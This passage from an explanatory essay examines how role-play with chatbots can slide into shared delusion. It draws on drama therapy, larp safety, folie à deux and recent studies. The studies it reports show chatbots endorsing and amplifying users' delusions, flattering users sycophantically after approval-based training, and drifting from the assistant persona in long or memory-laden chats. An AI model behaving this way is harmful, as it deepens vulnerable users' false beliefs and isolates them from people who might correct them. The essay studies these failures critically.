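Harms have received less attention. For *The benefits and hazards of psychodrama in the management of mental illness*, Ahmed and Tyrer (2025) interviewed five men who had done drama as part of their treatment. The men talked about purpose, motivation and company, but also about embarrassment and anger that came out too strongly. One said he had realised that "everything else was unimportant compared with acting", which Ahmed and Tyrer count as a benefit. The sample is tiny, and Tyrer knew all the men and had written plays they acted in. Ahmed and Tyrer point out that most research on drama therapy consists of uncontrolled studies by enthusiasts, which often don't report adverse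 effects. They recommend screening patients more carefully before offering them drama therapy.

### Patients who cannot hold the frame

Therapists' warnings are more specific than the trials. Pendzik observes that some people, especially children and psychotic patients, find leaving dramatic reality as hard as others find entering it. Pendzik's *The Six-Key Model for Assessment and Intervention in Drama Therapy* lists six things for a therapist to observe, the first of which is how a person enters and leaves the drama.

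According to Yotis, the danger depends on the role. Psychotic patients tend to be too far from ordinary social roles and too close to roles that match their delusions. When they play a role that matches their delusions, they "often lose their boundaries on stage" and believe that the drama and their life are the same. For example, a man who thinks he is a king might safely play a beggar but confuse the drama with his life when playing a king.

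Yotis doesn't conclude that therapists should always avoid such roles. They can have the patient replay the scene, taking into account how the rest of the group responded, and pay special attention to de-roling so that the patient doesn't continue the drama after the session.

The discussion afterwards can go wrong too. The psychodramatists Bender and Stadler described a patient who acted out part of his paranoia in a therapy group. The others tactfully told him that his story sounded improbable. He fled the clinic that evening, and two days later the police brought him back, soaked and confused. He might have left anyway, but a conversation that helps Ann separate herself from Hansel could feel very different to someone who wasn't playing a part.

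### Live-action role-play

Live-action role-players, or larpers, physically act out their characters, usually without a therapist present. They use the word "bleed" for feelings that spill over between player and character. Bleed can also happen to someone sitting at a computer. In *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities*, Bowman identifies bleed as one of the sources of conflict peculiar to role-playing, and long-term immersion in a character as a play style that can lead to conflict. The hobby site EN World's *RPG Evolution* similarly notes that people who have played a game for longer can experience more bleed.

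A player with bleed hasn't necessarily lost track of what is real. If Tom's character betrays Mara's, Mara may be annoyed with Tom over dinner even though she knows he didn't betray her. RPG Research's *LARP and Debriefing* describes this kind of confusing anger at both the character and the player. Role-players call the separation between character and player "alibi". It lets players distance themselves from what their characters did, but it doesn't always remove the feelings, and some players are uncomfortable talking about them.

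Geek Native's *Suggestions for safer larps* includes several safeguards that larpers have developed. Before the game, players can plan together how their characters will antagonise each other. During the game, anyone can say "cut" to leave a scene or "break" to slow it down. Players briefly step out of character to ask for consent before continuing an intense scene, and check on anyone who seems distressed. Afterwards, they debrief and swap stories from the game.

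People who work hard at immersion have made interruptions part of the game. An assistant can briefly step out of a saga without spoiling it, particularly if the user agreed to this at the start.

### Games that deny being games

Alternate reality games instead hide their fiction in the players' own world, under the slogan "This is not a game". A game might begin with coded messages in posters, clothing or music, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Alternate Reality Game*, and it has no explicit rules or roles. The aim is to make the world seem more meaningful. A player who searches a poster for a hidden message is doing for fun what the Mara who believes her story does with her manager's email.

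The game researcher Jane McGonigal argues that, in practice, such games don't turn players into believers, because players only pretend to believe and know they are pretending. Her paper *A Real Little Game* describes a "Pinocchio effect", the desire for a game to become real life or for everyday life to become a game. Players can want this very much without thinking it has happened.

Players of alternate reality games can also check what is part of the game. Dena argues in *Why ARGs Aren’t Hoaxes* that they learn to assess websites, look beyond the game's content and share what they find, which leaves "no chance of a hoax". That claim is too strong because it assumes that everyone who comes across a clue knows how to investigate it and wants to. According to SF Encyclopedia, designers also help by deliberately making the game's reality less than wholly convincing.

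An assistant shouldn't borrow this rule. In her private saga, Mara has no fellow players to ask and no suspicious website to look up. If she asks the narrator whether any of this is real, and the narrator stays in character and says yes, she loses her easiest way to check.

### What an open-ended chat can offer

Yotis cites the anthropologist Milton Singer's list of what sets a performance apart from the rest of life: a limited time span, a beginning and an end, an organised programme, performers, an audience, and a place and occasion. An open-ended chat has two performers but few of the other features. The table compares this kind of chat with therapy and larp.

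| Safeguard | Therapy or larp | Open-ended chat | Could an assistant supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed start and end | A session or game with a set length | The user can resume the story at any hour | Partly |
| A place | A separate room, stage or site | The screen Mara also uses to ask about shift work | Barely |
| Other people | A therapist, a group or fellow players | Usually nobody | No |
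| A way to stop | An agreed word, such as "cut" | The user can close the window | Yes |
| De-roling | A routine with props, movement and talk | The story may simply break off | Partly |

The agreed start is probably the most useful practice here, and it takes little effort. When Mara proposes the saga, the assistant can say that it would be glad to narrate and suggest one chapter for tonight. This puts their agreement that it is a story in writing. If Mara mentions the Warden two weeks later in a question about the real ward manager, the assistant can refer back to that agreement, provided it still has the text. The assistant can't enforce the ending, though, because Mara can ask for another chapter immediately.

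A stop word is nearly as easy. The user and the assistant could agree that if either of them writes "cut", the assistant will write the next message as itself and not as the narrator. Unlike closing the window, this lets them talk outside the story before the conversation ends. The assistant must still respond to the word this way after many hours of narration.

To help Mara de-role, the assistant could ask her to title the chapter or name something the Warden would do that she wouldn't, and then ask when her shift starts. That covers the verbal part of the routine, but there is no magazine to put back on the shelf, and the assistant can't see whether she has relaxed or her heart is still pounding. Keeping the saga in a separate chat would be a poor substitute for a separate room.

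The assistant can't replace other people. In a therapy group or a larp, somebody other than the narrator can notice that a scene has gone too far. The patients Yotis describes replay a scene in light of how the group responded. In a chat, the assistant is narrator, fellow player and audience at once, so if it gets carried away along with Mara, nobody is left to notice. It can still ask whether she has told a friend about the saga.

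Nobody has screened the user, either. Bowman describes a debate among role-players about whether the player, the group, the organiser, the designer or the whole community is responsible for safety. A chat has no group or organiser, so the remaining candidates are the user and the company that built the assistant.

All of these measures also assume that Mara knows she is playing. If she believes she is the Warden, there is no scene for "cut" to end, and she may hear a question about how she differs from the Warden as a test of faith. In that case, if Yotis is right, the Warden is also the most dangerous part she could play.

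## Folie à deux: how two people come to share a delusion

Suppose the Mara who believes in the Wardens shares a flat with her cousin, and they see almost nobody else. After a few months, the cousin also believes that the hospital is the Citadel. Psychiatrists call a delusion that two closely connected people share folie à deux, French for "madness of two". Jules Baillarger described such cases in 1860, according to the 2005 article *Folie à deux*, and Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret introduced the name in 1877. Sometimes a whole family shares the delusion.

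Several researchers now use the term "folie à deux" for what happens between some users and their chatbots. How well it fits depends on how two people come to share a delusion.

### The 1877 account

*Folie a Deux: Shared Psychotic Disorder in a Medical Unit* summarises Lasègue and Falret's three conditions for a shared delusion. An active, more intelligent person (the inducer) imposes the delusion on a more passive one (the recipient). The two live closely together with no outside influence. The delusion has some plausibility because it refers to their "common experience, hopes, and anxieties".

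Mara's cousin would probably find it hard to believe that Mara can fly. But if the cousin has always hoped that the family was meant for something, or is frightened of the hospital, she may find it quite easy to believe in a secret order of nurses.

On this account, only the inducer is ill, and the recipient's borrowed ideas fade quickly once the two live apart. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* explains that this is why doctors came to see separation as an important part of the treatment.

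In 1942, the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and distinguished four subtypes.

- In *folie imposée*, the recipient accepts the inducer's delusion without resistance and gives it up after separation.
- In *folie communiquée*, the recipient resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after separation.
- In *folie simultanée*, two predisposed people develop the same delusion at about the same time, and neither induces it in the other.
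- In *folie induite*, someone who already has delusions adds another person's to their own.

Lasègue and Falret's account fits only *folie imposée*. If Mara and her cousin developed their belief simultaneously, moving the cousin out may change little.

### What later cases add

Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, compared the old account with published cases. They found 42 usable cases from 1993 to 2005 and compared them with an earlier review of 61 cases from 1942 to 1993.

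The case reports mentioned isolation for 27 of the 42 newer pairs and for more than four fifths of the older ones. Just over half of the newer pairs were couples, and all but one of the rest were close relatives. Most of the delusions were persecutory or grandiose. In 98% of the newer cases, the recipient held the delusion as intensely as the inducer did.

The recipients were often less healthy than Lasègue and Falret assumed. Twelve of the 42 had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression, as did 89% in the earlier review. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the inducer may have triggered an illness the recipient would have developed anyway.

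Part of Arnone and colleagues' argument is weak. Ten inducers and five recipients had a psychiatric history before the shared delusion, and they take the lack of a statistically significant difference as a sign that the two groups are similar. With so few people, a real difference could easily be missed. Heredity can't explain everything, since most couples aren't blood relatives. But the other diagnoses make it hard to believe that recipients are usually healthy people who are merely suggestible.

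Arnone and colleagues also conclude that separation is often not enough. Only eight recipients were treated with separation alone, while 13 had it together with medication. These numbers show which treatments doctors chose, and when a recipient recovers after getting both, nobody can tell which one helped. An earlier case report by the same team is better evidence, because the symptoms in that case didn't disappear after the pair separated.

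The DSM-IV called folie à deux shared psychotic disorder, and the ICD-10 called it induced delusional disorder. The DSM-5 dropped the separate diagnosis in 2013, so clinicians now diagnose the person who took on the delusion by their own symptoms. The manual keeps only a residual category for delusional symptoms that arise in a relationship with a deluded person. Bout, Berhili and colleagues (2019), in *Folie à deux ou le partage de symptômes comme modalité relationnelle*, trace this history and call the condition rare and controversial. In the family they describe, the relatives shared negative symptoms as well as delusions.

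### The analyst who joined the empire

In the best-known story of a shared delusion, a therapist takes on his patient's delusion. Robert Lindner, a psychoanalyst in Baltimore, published it as "The Jet-Propelled Couch" in *Harper's Magazine* in the winter of 1954–55 and then in his book *The Fifty-Minute Hour* (SF Encyclopedia, *Lindner, Robert*).

Lindner calls his patient Kirk Allen and describes him as a research physicist at a secret government installation. Allen's superiors sent him for treatment after he covered official reports with pictographs, which turned out to be notes about his visits to other planets.

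Allen had grown up on a Pacific island, lonely and mostly ignored by his parents, and a governess had sexually abused him. As a boy, he found a series of adventure novels whose hero shared his name. He read them again and again, became convinced they were about him, and started adding to them. As an adult, he believed he could leave his desk, spend a year as lord of a planet in an interplanetary empire, and return to find that only minutes had passed.

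He documented all of this carefully and gave Lindner about 12,000 typed pages of biography, a glossary of more than 100 pages, 82 colour maps, 12 family trees, and 306 drawings of animals, weapons, furniture and the like.

Lindner tried conventional methods for over a year without success. He then decided to enter the fantasy to try to free Allen from it. He studied the records as though they were true, and whenever he found a discrepancy he sent Allen to the library in his palace to check. Allen went happily at first, but his enthusiasm waned while Lindner's grew. Lindner already loved science fiction, and he later admitted that he "for a time and to some degree shared his obsession".

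One day, while they were going over a technical detail, Lindner noticed that Allen looked uncomfortable and asked what was wrong. Allen said he had realised some time earlier that he had never made any of the trips, and had been making things up ever since. Lindner asked why he had kept pretending, and Allen answered, "Because I felt you wanted me to!"

Allen had begun as the inducer. By the end, he was performing the delusion for Lindner, who still found it absorbing.

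Allen's case offers some support for joining a delusion, since he gave his up only after Lindner joined him. Having to reconcile star maps on demand may have turned the empire into a chore. But joining also had a drawback, because Allen kept pretending for an analyst who seemed to need the story. An assistant that asks every night what happened at the Citadel could put Mara in the same position. She might be ready to drop the Warden and still feel obliged to continue the story for the assistant. Lindner found out that Allen was pretending because he could see Allen's face, which an assistant can't see.

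### What one literary case cannot show

The psychologist Alan Elms spent more than 20 years trying to identify the patient. In *Behind the Jet-Propelled Couch*, Elms (2002) finds good evidence that the patient existed, since Lindner's widow and brother both remembered meeting him. But Lindner had a professional duty to disguise the man's identity, so he may have invented the physics, the island and perhaps the novels. Lindner's widow burned his papers before Elms contacted her.

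Elms thinks the patient was probably Paul Linebarger, a political scientist who wrote science fiction under the name Cordwainer Smith. The evidence is circumstantial, and Elms acknowledges that Lindner may have merged two patients into one.

The cure is uncertain too. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett wrote that the patient had the same manic-depressive episodes for the rest of his life and kept drawing maps of his planet. She remembered seeing one of these maps at an art centre in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Elms and a fellow researcher looked for the man who drew it but found no trace of him, so the relapse is as poorly documented as the recovery.

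The confession is also weak evidence. Only Allen could say when he stopped believing, and he had just admitted to lying to his analyst. Elms suspects that he lied about more than this. If the patient was Linebarger, he had a security clearance to protect and so a reason to misrepresent his symptoms, and Lindner apparently never explored how much else was untrue. The patient may therefore have been less deluded from the start than Lindner believed.

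Even if every word is accurate, nobody knows whether Allen would have tired of the empire anyway if Lindner had kept his distance.

### A loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. It proposes a process called bidirectional belief amplification, in which a user and a chatbot take turns strengthening the same belief. With Mara, it might go as follows.

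1. Mara asks whether the ward manager's email was a coded warning.
2. The chatbot, which tends toward sycophancy, partly agrees.
3. Mara takes the reply as independent confirmation from something knowledgeable. Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already thinks, makes it more convincing.
4. She writes back with more certainty. Her message joins the context, and the chatbot's next reply builds on it.

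Attachment can strengthen the loop. If Mara comes to see the chatbot as a friend who understands her, she may question it less and spend less time with people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "single-person echo chamber", in which a user's own interpretations come back distorted and amplified. They expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do.

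They tested the loop by simulating conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

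Across 300 conversations, paranoia in a user's message predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (coefficient 0.450), and paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (0.374). Both coefficients control for each party's own earlier paranoia and for how far the conversation had gone.

This is stronger evidence about the chatbot than about the user. The simulated user was itself a language model, which adapts to the text it is given, so it might have picked up paranoia from the chatbot that a person would have dismissed. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal only a limited amount about human thinking.

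### Nineteen people's chat logs

Real conversations provide better evidence. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. Most of the logs with an identifiable model came from GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to identify messages that endorsed a delusion, excluding jokes, metaphors and storytelling. It flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

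They then modelled four routes of influence, since each party can affect the other's later messages and its own. Each route has a running score, *z*, which rises with each delusional message and then shrinks by a constant proportion every turn. The score multiplied by a weight, β, is the amount the route adds to the log-odds of the next message being delusional. With a decay rate of λ, a message's influence halves every ln 2/λ turns.

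| Route | Weight (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted much longer, so it could build up. The estimates imply that if a chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, its influence on itself grows to about four times that of a single reply. If a user endorses the delusion in every message, their influence on the chatbot grows by only about 30%, because most of the earlier effect has already faded. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

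If this is right, the problem is partly that the assistant agrees with the user and partly that it builds on its own earlier replies. Once it has written that the flame chose Mara, it tends to keep writing that way, even when her latest message doesn't call for it. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

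The chatbots' messages also helped to predict what users wrote next. When the researchers removed the chatbots' influence on users from their statistical model, it fitted the data significantly worse. This is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo their users, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's beliefs, because a sleepless night or a change of topic could make both parties' messages more delusional.

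The labels may also be unreliable. The labelling model was given each message along with the three before it, so one delusional message might have affected the labels of the next few, which would look like influence. Human raters agreed with one another only moderately. The 19 people had severe experiences and donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so the results can't be applied to users in general.

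Mehta and colleagues also report that some conversations seemed to start as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real belief. They don't say how many, and the labels are probably least reliable for these conversations, because a message sent during that change could be either a line in a story or a sincere claim.

### Four roles and a spiral

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Flathers, Roux and Torous distinguish four roles a chatbot can play in a delusion. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarises them. The examples in the table are invented.

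| Role of the chatbot | What happens | With Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | New symptoms appear in a previously healthy person | She had no such beliefs before the saga |
| Amplifier | Existing symptoms get worse | She already suspected that the hospital was watching her, and the assistant agreed |
| Coauthor | User and chatbot develop a harmful narrative together | They write the order's history and plan what she must do on the ward |
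| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | She believes the assistant is a captured Warden |

One conversation could fit several of these. Augustin and colleagues point out that catalysts are hard to tell from amplifiers in the reported cases, most of which include no structured psychiatric assessment.

They propose that three features of chatbots combine into an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have been through one. The first is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot picks up the user's words and sentence patterns. In a study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved toward the model's style more gradually. The second is hyperpersonalized generation, in which the chatbot builds new material from the user's ideas and history, for instance by giving the Wardens a founder who resembles Mara's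 grandmother. The third is sycophancy.

Augustin and colleagues cite separate evidence for each feature but present the combination as a hypothesis. In a game, using Mara's vocabulary and inventing that founder are good narration, and only the sycophancy would be out of place. A company could therefore hardly remove all of these features without making the assistant worse at telling stories.

### How far the comparison holds

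The isolation in folie à deux has a close parallel in chatbot use. A user may live in a crowded house, but nobody else takes part in the chat. Mara's cousin would eventually get bored with the Citadel, whereas a chatbot will usually keep discussing a subject for as long as the user does. In a case report by Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient recalls a conversation that was "never-ending because the computer can always reply".

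The roles of inducer and recipient fit less well. Augustin and colleagues think folie à deux should remain a metaphor here, because the user and chatbot develop the delusion together, with nobody around to correct them, rather than one passing a finished delusion to the other. In the 1877 account, the inducer supplies both the idea and the authority that makes it convincing, whereas with a chatbot, the user often supplies the idea and the chatbot makes it sound authoritative. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated the accuracy of AI and trusted longer explanations more, even when these were no more accurate.

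The most obvious difference is that a chatbot arguably believes nothing. Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for its ability to play a character who has beliefs. In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) assume that chatbots aren't conscious and argue that this is part of the danger. They use the term "ontological dissonance" for the conflict between the appearance of a companion and the absence of anyone there. Most people resolve it by treating the chatbot as a tool. A lonely or distressed user may instead decide that somebody is there but can't speak freely.

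Brosnahan and Lipińska connect this with what Bateson and colleagues called a double bind, a situation in which a person receives incompatible demands and can't comfortably leave. The chatbot's warmth invites the user to treat it as a companion, while its disclaimers say that it isn't one. If the user asks about this, the chatbot denies having feelings in the same attentive tone as before, so the denial can sound like something a friend was ordered to say. Mara's cousin risks a quarrel when she objects to something, which gives her objection some weight. Brosnahan and Lipińska think users don't feel a chatbot's objections as real opposition because it risks nothing by objecting.

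Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test how users respond to disclaimers. A chatbot's lack of a stake in the delusion could also be an advantage. Lindner had come to enjoy the empire, which presumably made it harder for him to see that Allen had left it. If Mara opens a new chat and the assistant keeps no memory of the old one, its share of the delusion disappears at once. No human recipient could drop a delusion that quickly, but Mara can restore the assistant's share just as fast by pasting in the last chapter.

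Others doubt that anything fundamentally new is going on. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, regard the reported cases as familiar psychopathology in a contemporary form, since people had delusions about radio and television too. But they agree that a chatbot's interactivity makes collusion easier. A viewer who thought a newsreader was sending her secret messages couldn't ask the newsreader to confirm it, whereas a chatbot user can ask and be told yes.

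The comparison matters most in practice when deciding whether separation would help. On the classical account, separating the two people helps the recipient but does little for the inducer. If the chatbot was a catalyst, Mara is in something like the recipient's position, and a break from the chatbot might be enough. If it only amplified a delusion she already had, the delusion would probably persist after she closed the chat.

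Shah and Morrin describe an attempt at this kind of separation. Their patient had developed mania and grandiose delusions after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had talked at length with ChatGPT. Hospital staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His grandiose ideas diminished over two weeks, but in that time he also took an antipsychotic, received psychological treatment and began to sleep normally. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and leave open whether the chatbot contributed at all.

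## Why a language model keeps a user's story going

Mehta and colleagues found in their chat logs that once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep endorsing it. The way a language model produces text explains much of this, and the same explanation applies to Mara's saga even if nobody involved has a delusion.

### Continuing the text

A language model reads the context and calculates how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this probability as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens already in the context. The formula doesn't separate fact from fiction. How the model continues "the flame chose" depends on what tends to follow such text in the training data, which includes novels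 and screenplays.

The view that chatbots play roles comes largely from this paper, which built on a 2022 text by the pseudonymous writer Janus. A company typically opens each conversation with text the user doesn't see, describing a friendly and helpful assistant. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say. But the description is short, and the conversation keeps adding more text. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a user can thereby coax the model, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a quite different role. After forty messages about the Citadel, the context describes a narrator of heroic fantasy in far more detail than an assistant.

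The training data also supplies plots. The love triangle is a familiar one, so a chatbot given the right prompts will start to play the rejected lover. In fantasy novels, when a young woman asks the old gatekeeper whether she is the chosen one, he rarely responds with concern for her health, so a chatbot playing the gatekeeper may not either.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer because it has no plot worked out in advance. Their example is the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot that is supposed to have thought of an object hasn't settled on one. If the player asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. Mara's story has no hidden answer either, so the narrator might confidently tell her that the night porter sent the coded warning in her email, then name the ward manager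 if she asked it to generate that reply again.

On this view, the assistant is also a role. Landy went back to being himself when he stopped playing Derick's father, but a model that steps out of the story moves to another character. It does this only if training and context have made that character likely. The paper mainly describes models before companies train them further, so it can't establish how reliably that training keeps a model in the assistant role.

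### Earlier replies as precedent

A model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context and, in Shanahan and colleagues' phrase, "carry on in the same vein". Those examples include its own replies, so each time the assistant answers Mara as the keeper of the gate, it adds another example of the assistant talking that way.

The earlier conversation can strongly affect whether a model goes along with a user's story. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe during three weeks with ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Journalists gave parts of the transcript to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times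 report from August 2025. But when Brooks had described the discovery to Gemini in a new chat, Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

The models in the test had not written the earlier replies, but it was enough that the context presented them as the assistant's. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks went to Gemini with a doubt, and expressing doubt makes a doubtful answer more likely. Still, fewer than 20 messages of someone else's conversation were enough to get two companies' models to join in.

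Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read parts of the transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines". She said that by that point the story was about earth-shattering mathematics, and advice to take a break and talk to a friend would have been a "pretty lame" next line.

The company's hidden instructions, meanwhile, make up less and less of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed mechanism, attention decay, in which the instructions carry less weight in the model's calculations as the conversation grows. In an experiment that *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises, copies of LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from their assigned personalities within eight rounds of talking to each other.

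Starting a new chat used to remove all of this. Many assistants now carry information from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats in February 2025. Toner pointed out that a fresh chat with memory is "actually not fresh". The New York Times noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time the feature arrived. This is weak evidence that memory was the cause, because OpenAI also released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT that April.

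Memory between conversations could make an assistant especially likely to lose track of the fact that a story is fiction. Suppose Mara and the assistant agreed on Monday that the saga was a game, and the software summarized the evening in a note that reads "User is the last Warden and starts at the Citadel this week." On Thursday the assistant would have a record of Mara's title but not of the agreement that it was part of a game.

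### Training on approval

Continuation alone doesn't explain why the story so often flatters the user, because a model that only continued text would continue a tragedy about a failed nurse just as readily. The tendency to praise comes from a later stage of training.

1. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model learns from these choices to predict how much people will like a reply.
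3. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher on that prediction.

If people prefer praise slightly more often than it is deserved, the score and the training both reward praise. "Users tend to like the models telling them that they're great," Toner said. *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience*, a newsletter essay, makes the same point by citing a 2026 study in *Science* in which chatbot users preferred and trusted sycophantic replies to their accounts of personal conflicts. Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update within days, so people evidently don't like unlimited flattery, though they may still like more of it than is good for them.

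A person comparing two replies sees them only briefly and doesn't see what happens to the user over the following month. Given the choice between "The flame chose you, Warden" and "Have you been sleeping?", many people would probably pick the first, which would be the right choice if the user were playing a game.

When a user frames her life as an epic, the model's tendency to continue the story and its tendency to please her favor the same kind of reply. She is the epic's hero, so a reply that fits the story will usually please her too. A faithful continuation would flatter her less if she told her life as a comedy of errors.

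### Agreement and mirroring

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which is harder to notice because a model can do it without endorsing anything. If Mara asks about the vaccination email and the assistant replies that she is right to see a warning in it, that is agreement sycophancy. If it explains hospital vaccination rules as one of the ways institutions keep watch on newcomers, that is perspective sycophancy, because it describes the world as she sees it without telling her she is right.

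For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models ten accounts of personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. Each account ended by asking whether the writer was in the wrong, and the forum's users had judged that the writer was. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the writer was at fault. The models answered without any context, with a student's real conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations.

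| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the models, a short profile of the user had a far larger effect than the full record of what the user had written. The profile came with an instruction to personalise answers, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Commercial memory features are also meant to personalise answers. The effect isn't inevitable, as the results for GPT 5.1 show.

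Some models became more agreeable even when the context contained nothing about the user. When the researchers filled it with ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual topics and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To measure mirroring, the study had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views, without knowing which ones drew on their conversations. Context alone made no significant difference. But when a model had correctly guessed a student's politics, its explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale. The study didn't test beliefs like Mara's, but an assistant has much less to guess in her case, because she spells out her worldview when she writes about the Citadel every night.

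### Affirmative narration

The literary scholars Roine, Refsum and Rettberg have studied what this looks like in transcripts. In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), they use the term "affirmative narration" for storytelling that keeps users engaged and persuades them that the chatbot is useful. It combines three mechanisms.

The chatbot first leads the user to see it as an intelligent and reliable character. In *I Would Prefer Not to Be Publicly Shamed*, an account of a conference where Refsum presented the work, Pullinger (2026) mentions the chatbot's use of "I" for itself as part of this step. Next, the chatbot activates a masterplot, a story template that recurs throughout a culture, such as the brave warrior's quest or the Cinderella romance. Finally, it uses the character and the plot to affirm and isolate the user.

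A quest story makes the last step easy because it already has roles for people who object. Suppose Mara's cousin says that the Wardens don't exist. In a story about a secret order, the cousin becomes the relative who can't see the flame, and her objection confirms the plot. An assistant can cast her this way without any hostility toward her, because that is what comes next in stories of this kind.

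The analysis is a close reading of selected cases, which range from a journalist's unsettling experiment with a chatbot to users who had delusions or killed themselves. Some of the transcripts became public through lawsuits. The cases show that chatbots can tell stories this way, but not how often they do, and many harmless sagas presumably contain the same three mechanisms. Pullinger also reports a bolder hypothesis, that some men killed themselves after their chatbots had led them for months through a warrior plot, which often ends in a noble death. Nobody can test this without similar conversations that lacked the plot. The hero's-journey exercise avoids this possible risk because Rogers and colleagues' version ends with a legacy that a living person can describe. A last stand at the gate conventionally ends with the hero's death, and an assistant shouldn't write that ending for someone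 who believes the gate is real.

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg describe affirmative narration as a strategy for maximising engagement, but no one can tell from a transcript whether any company intended that. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who looked at Brooks's conversation for the New York Times, said its cliffhangers might come from the thrillers and film scripts in the training data or from tuning for engagement. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, said the company instead optimises ChatGPT for retention, meaning that people come back regularly but don't stay for hours. That is only partly reassuring, since cliffhangers are also a fairly good way to bring people back.

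### Finding the assistant inside a model

So far, the evidence for the role-play view comes from what models write. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers can treat them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and check whether a direction in that space corresponds to a trait. The team found a direction for the assistant character in five steps.

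1. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and leviathan. Every role came with five different instructions and 240 questions, which made 1,200 replies.
2. Another model judged whether each reply really took on the role, and the team discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a typical point for each role.
4. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself.
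5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant.

The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, which runs from theatrical characters at one end to the assistant at the other. In a separate analysis, the team looked for the largest difference among the roles without specifying which point was the assistant, and found nearly the same direction in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the assistant, while bards, ghosts and prophets were far from it.

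Lu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the axis while the models wrote. When they pushed Qwen moderately away from the assistant end while it was playing an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. A harder push often produced mystical, poetic prose. When they pushed models that had not yet had any assistant training toward the assistant end, the models wrote more about being a therapist or consultant and less about having a religious or spiritual purpose. So the assistant seems to derive from helpful professionals in the training data, while an epic with prophecies calls for characters from the opposite end of the axis.

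### Which conversations cause drift

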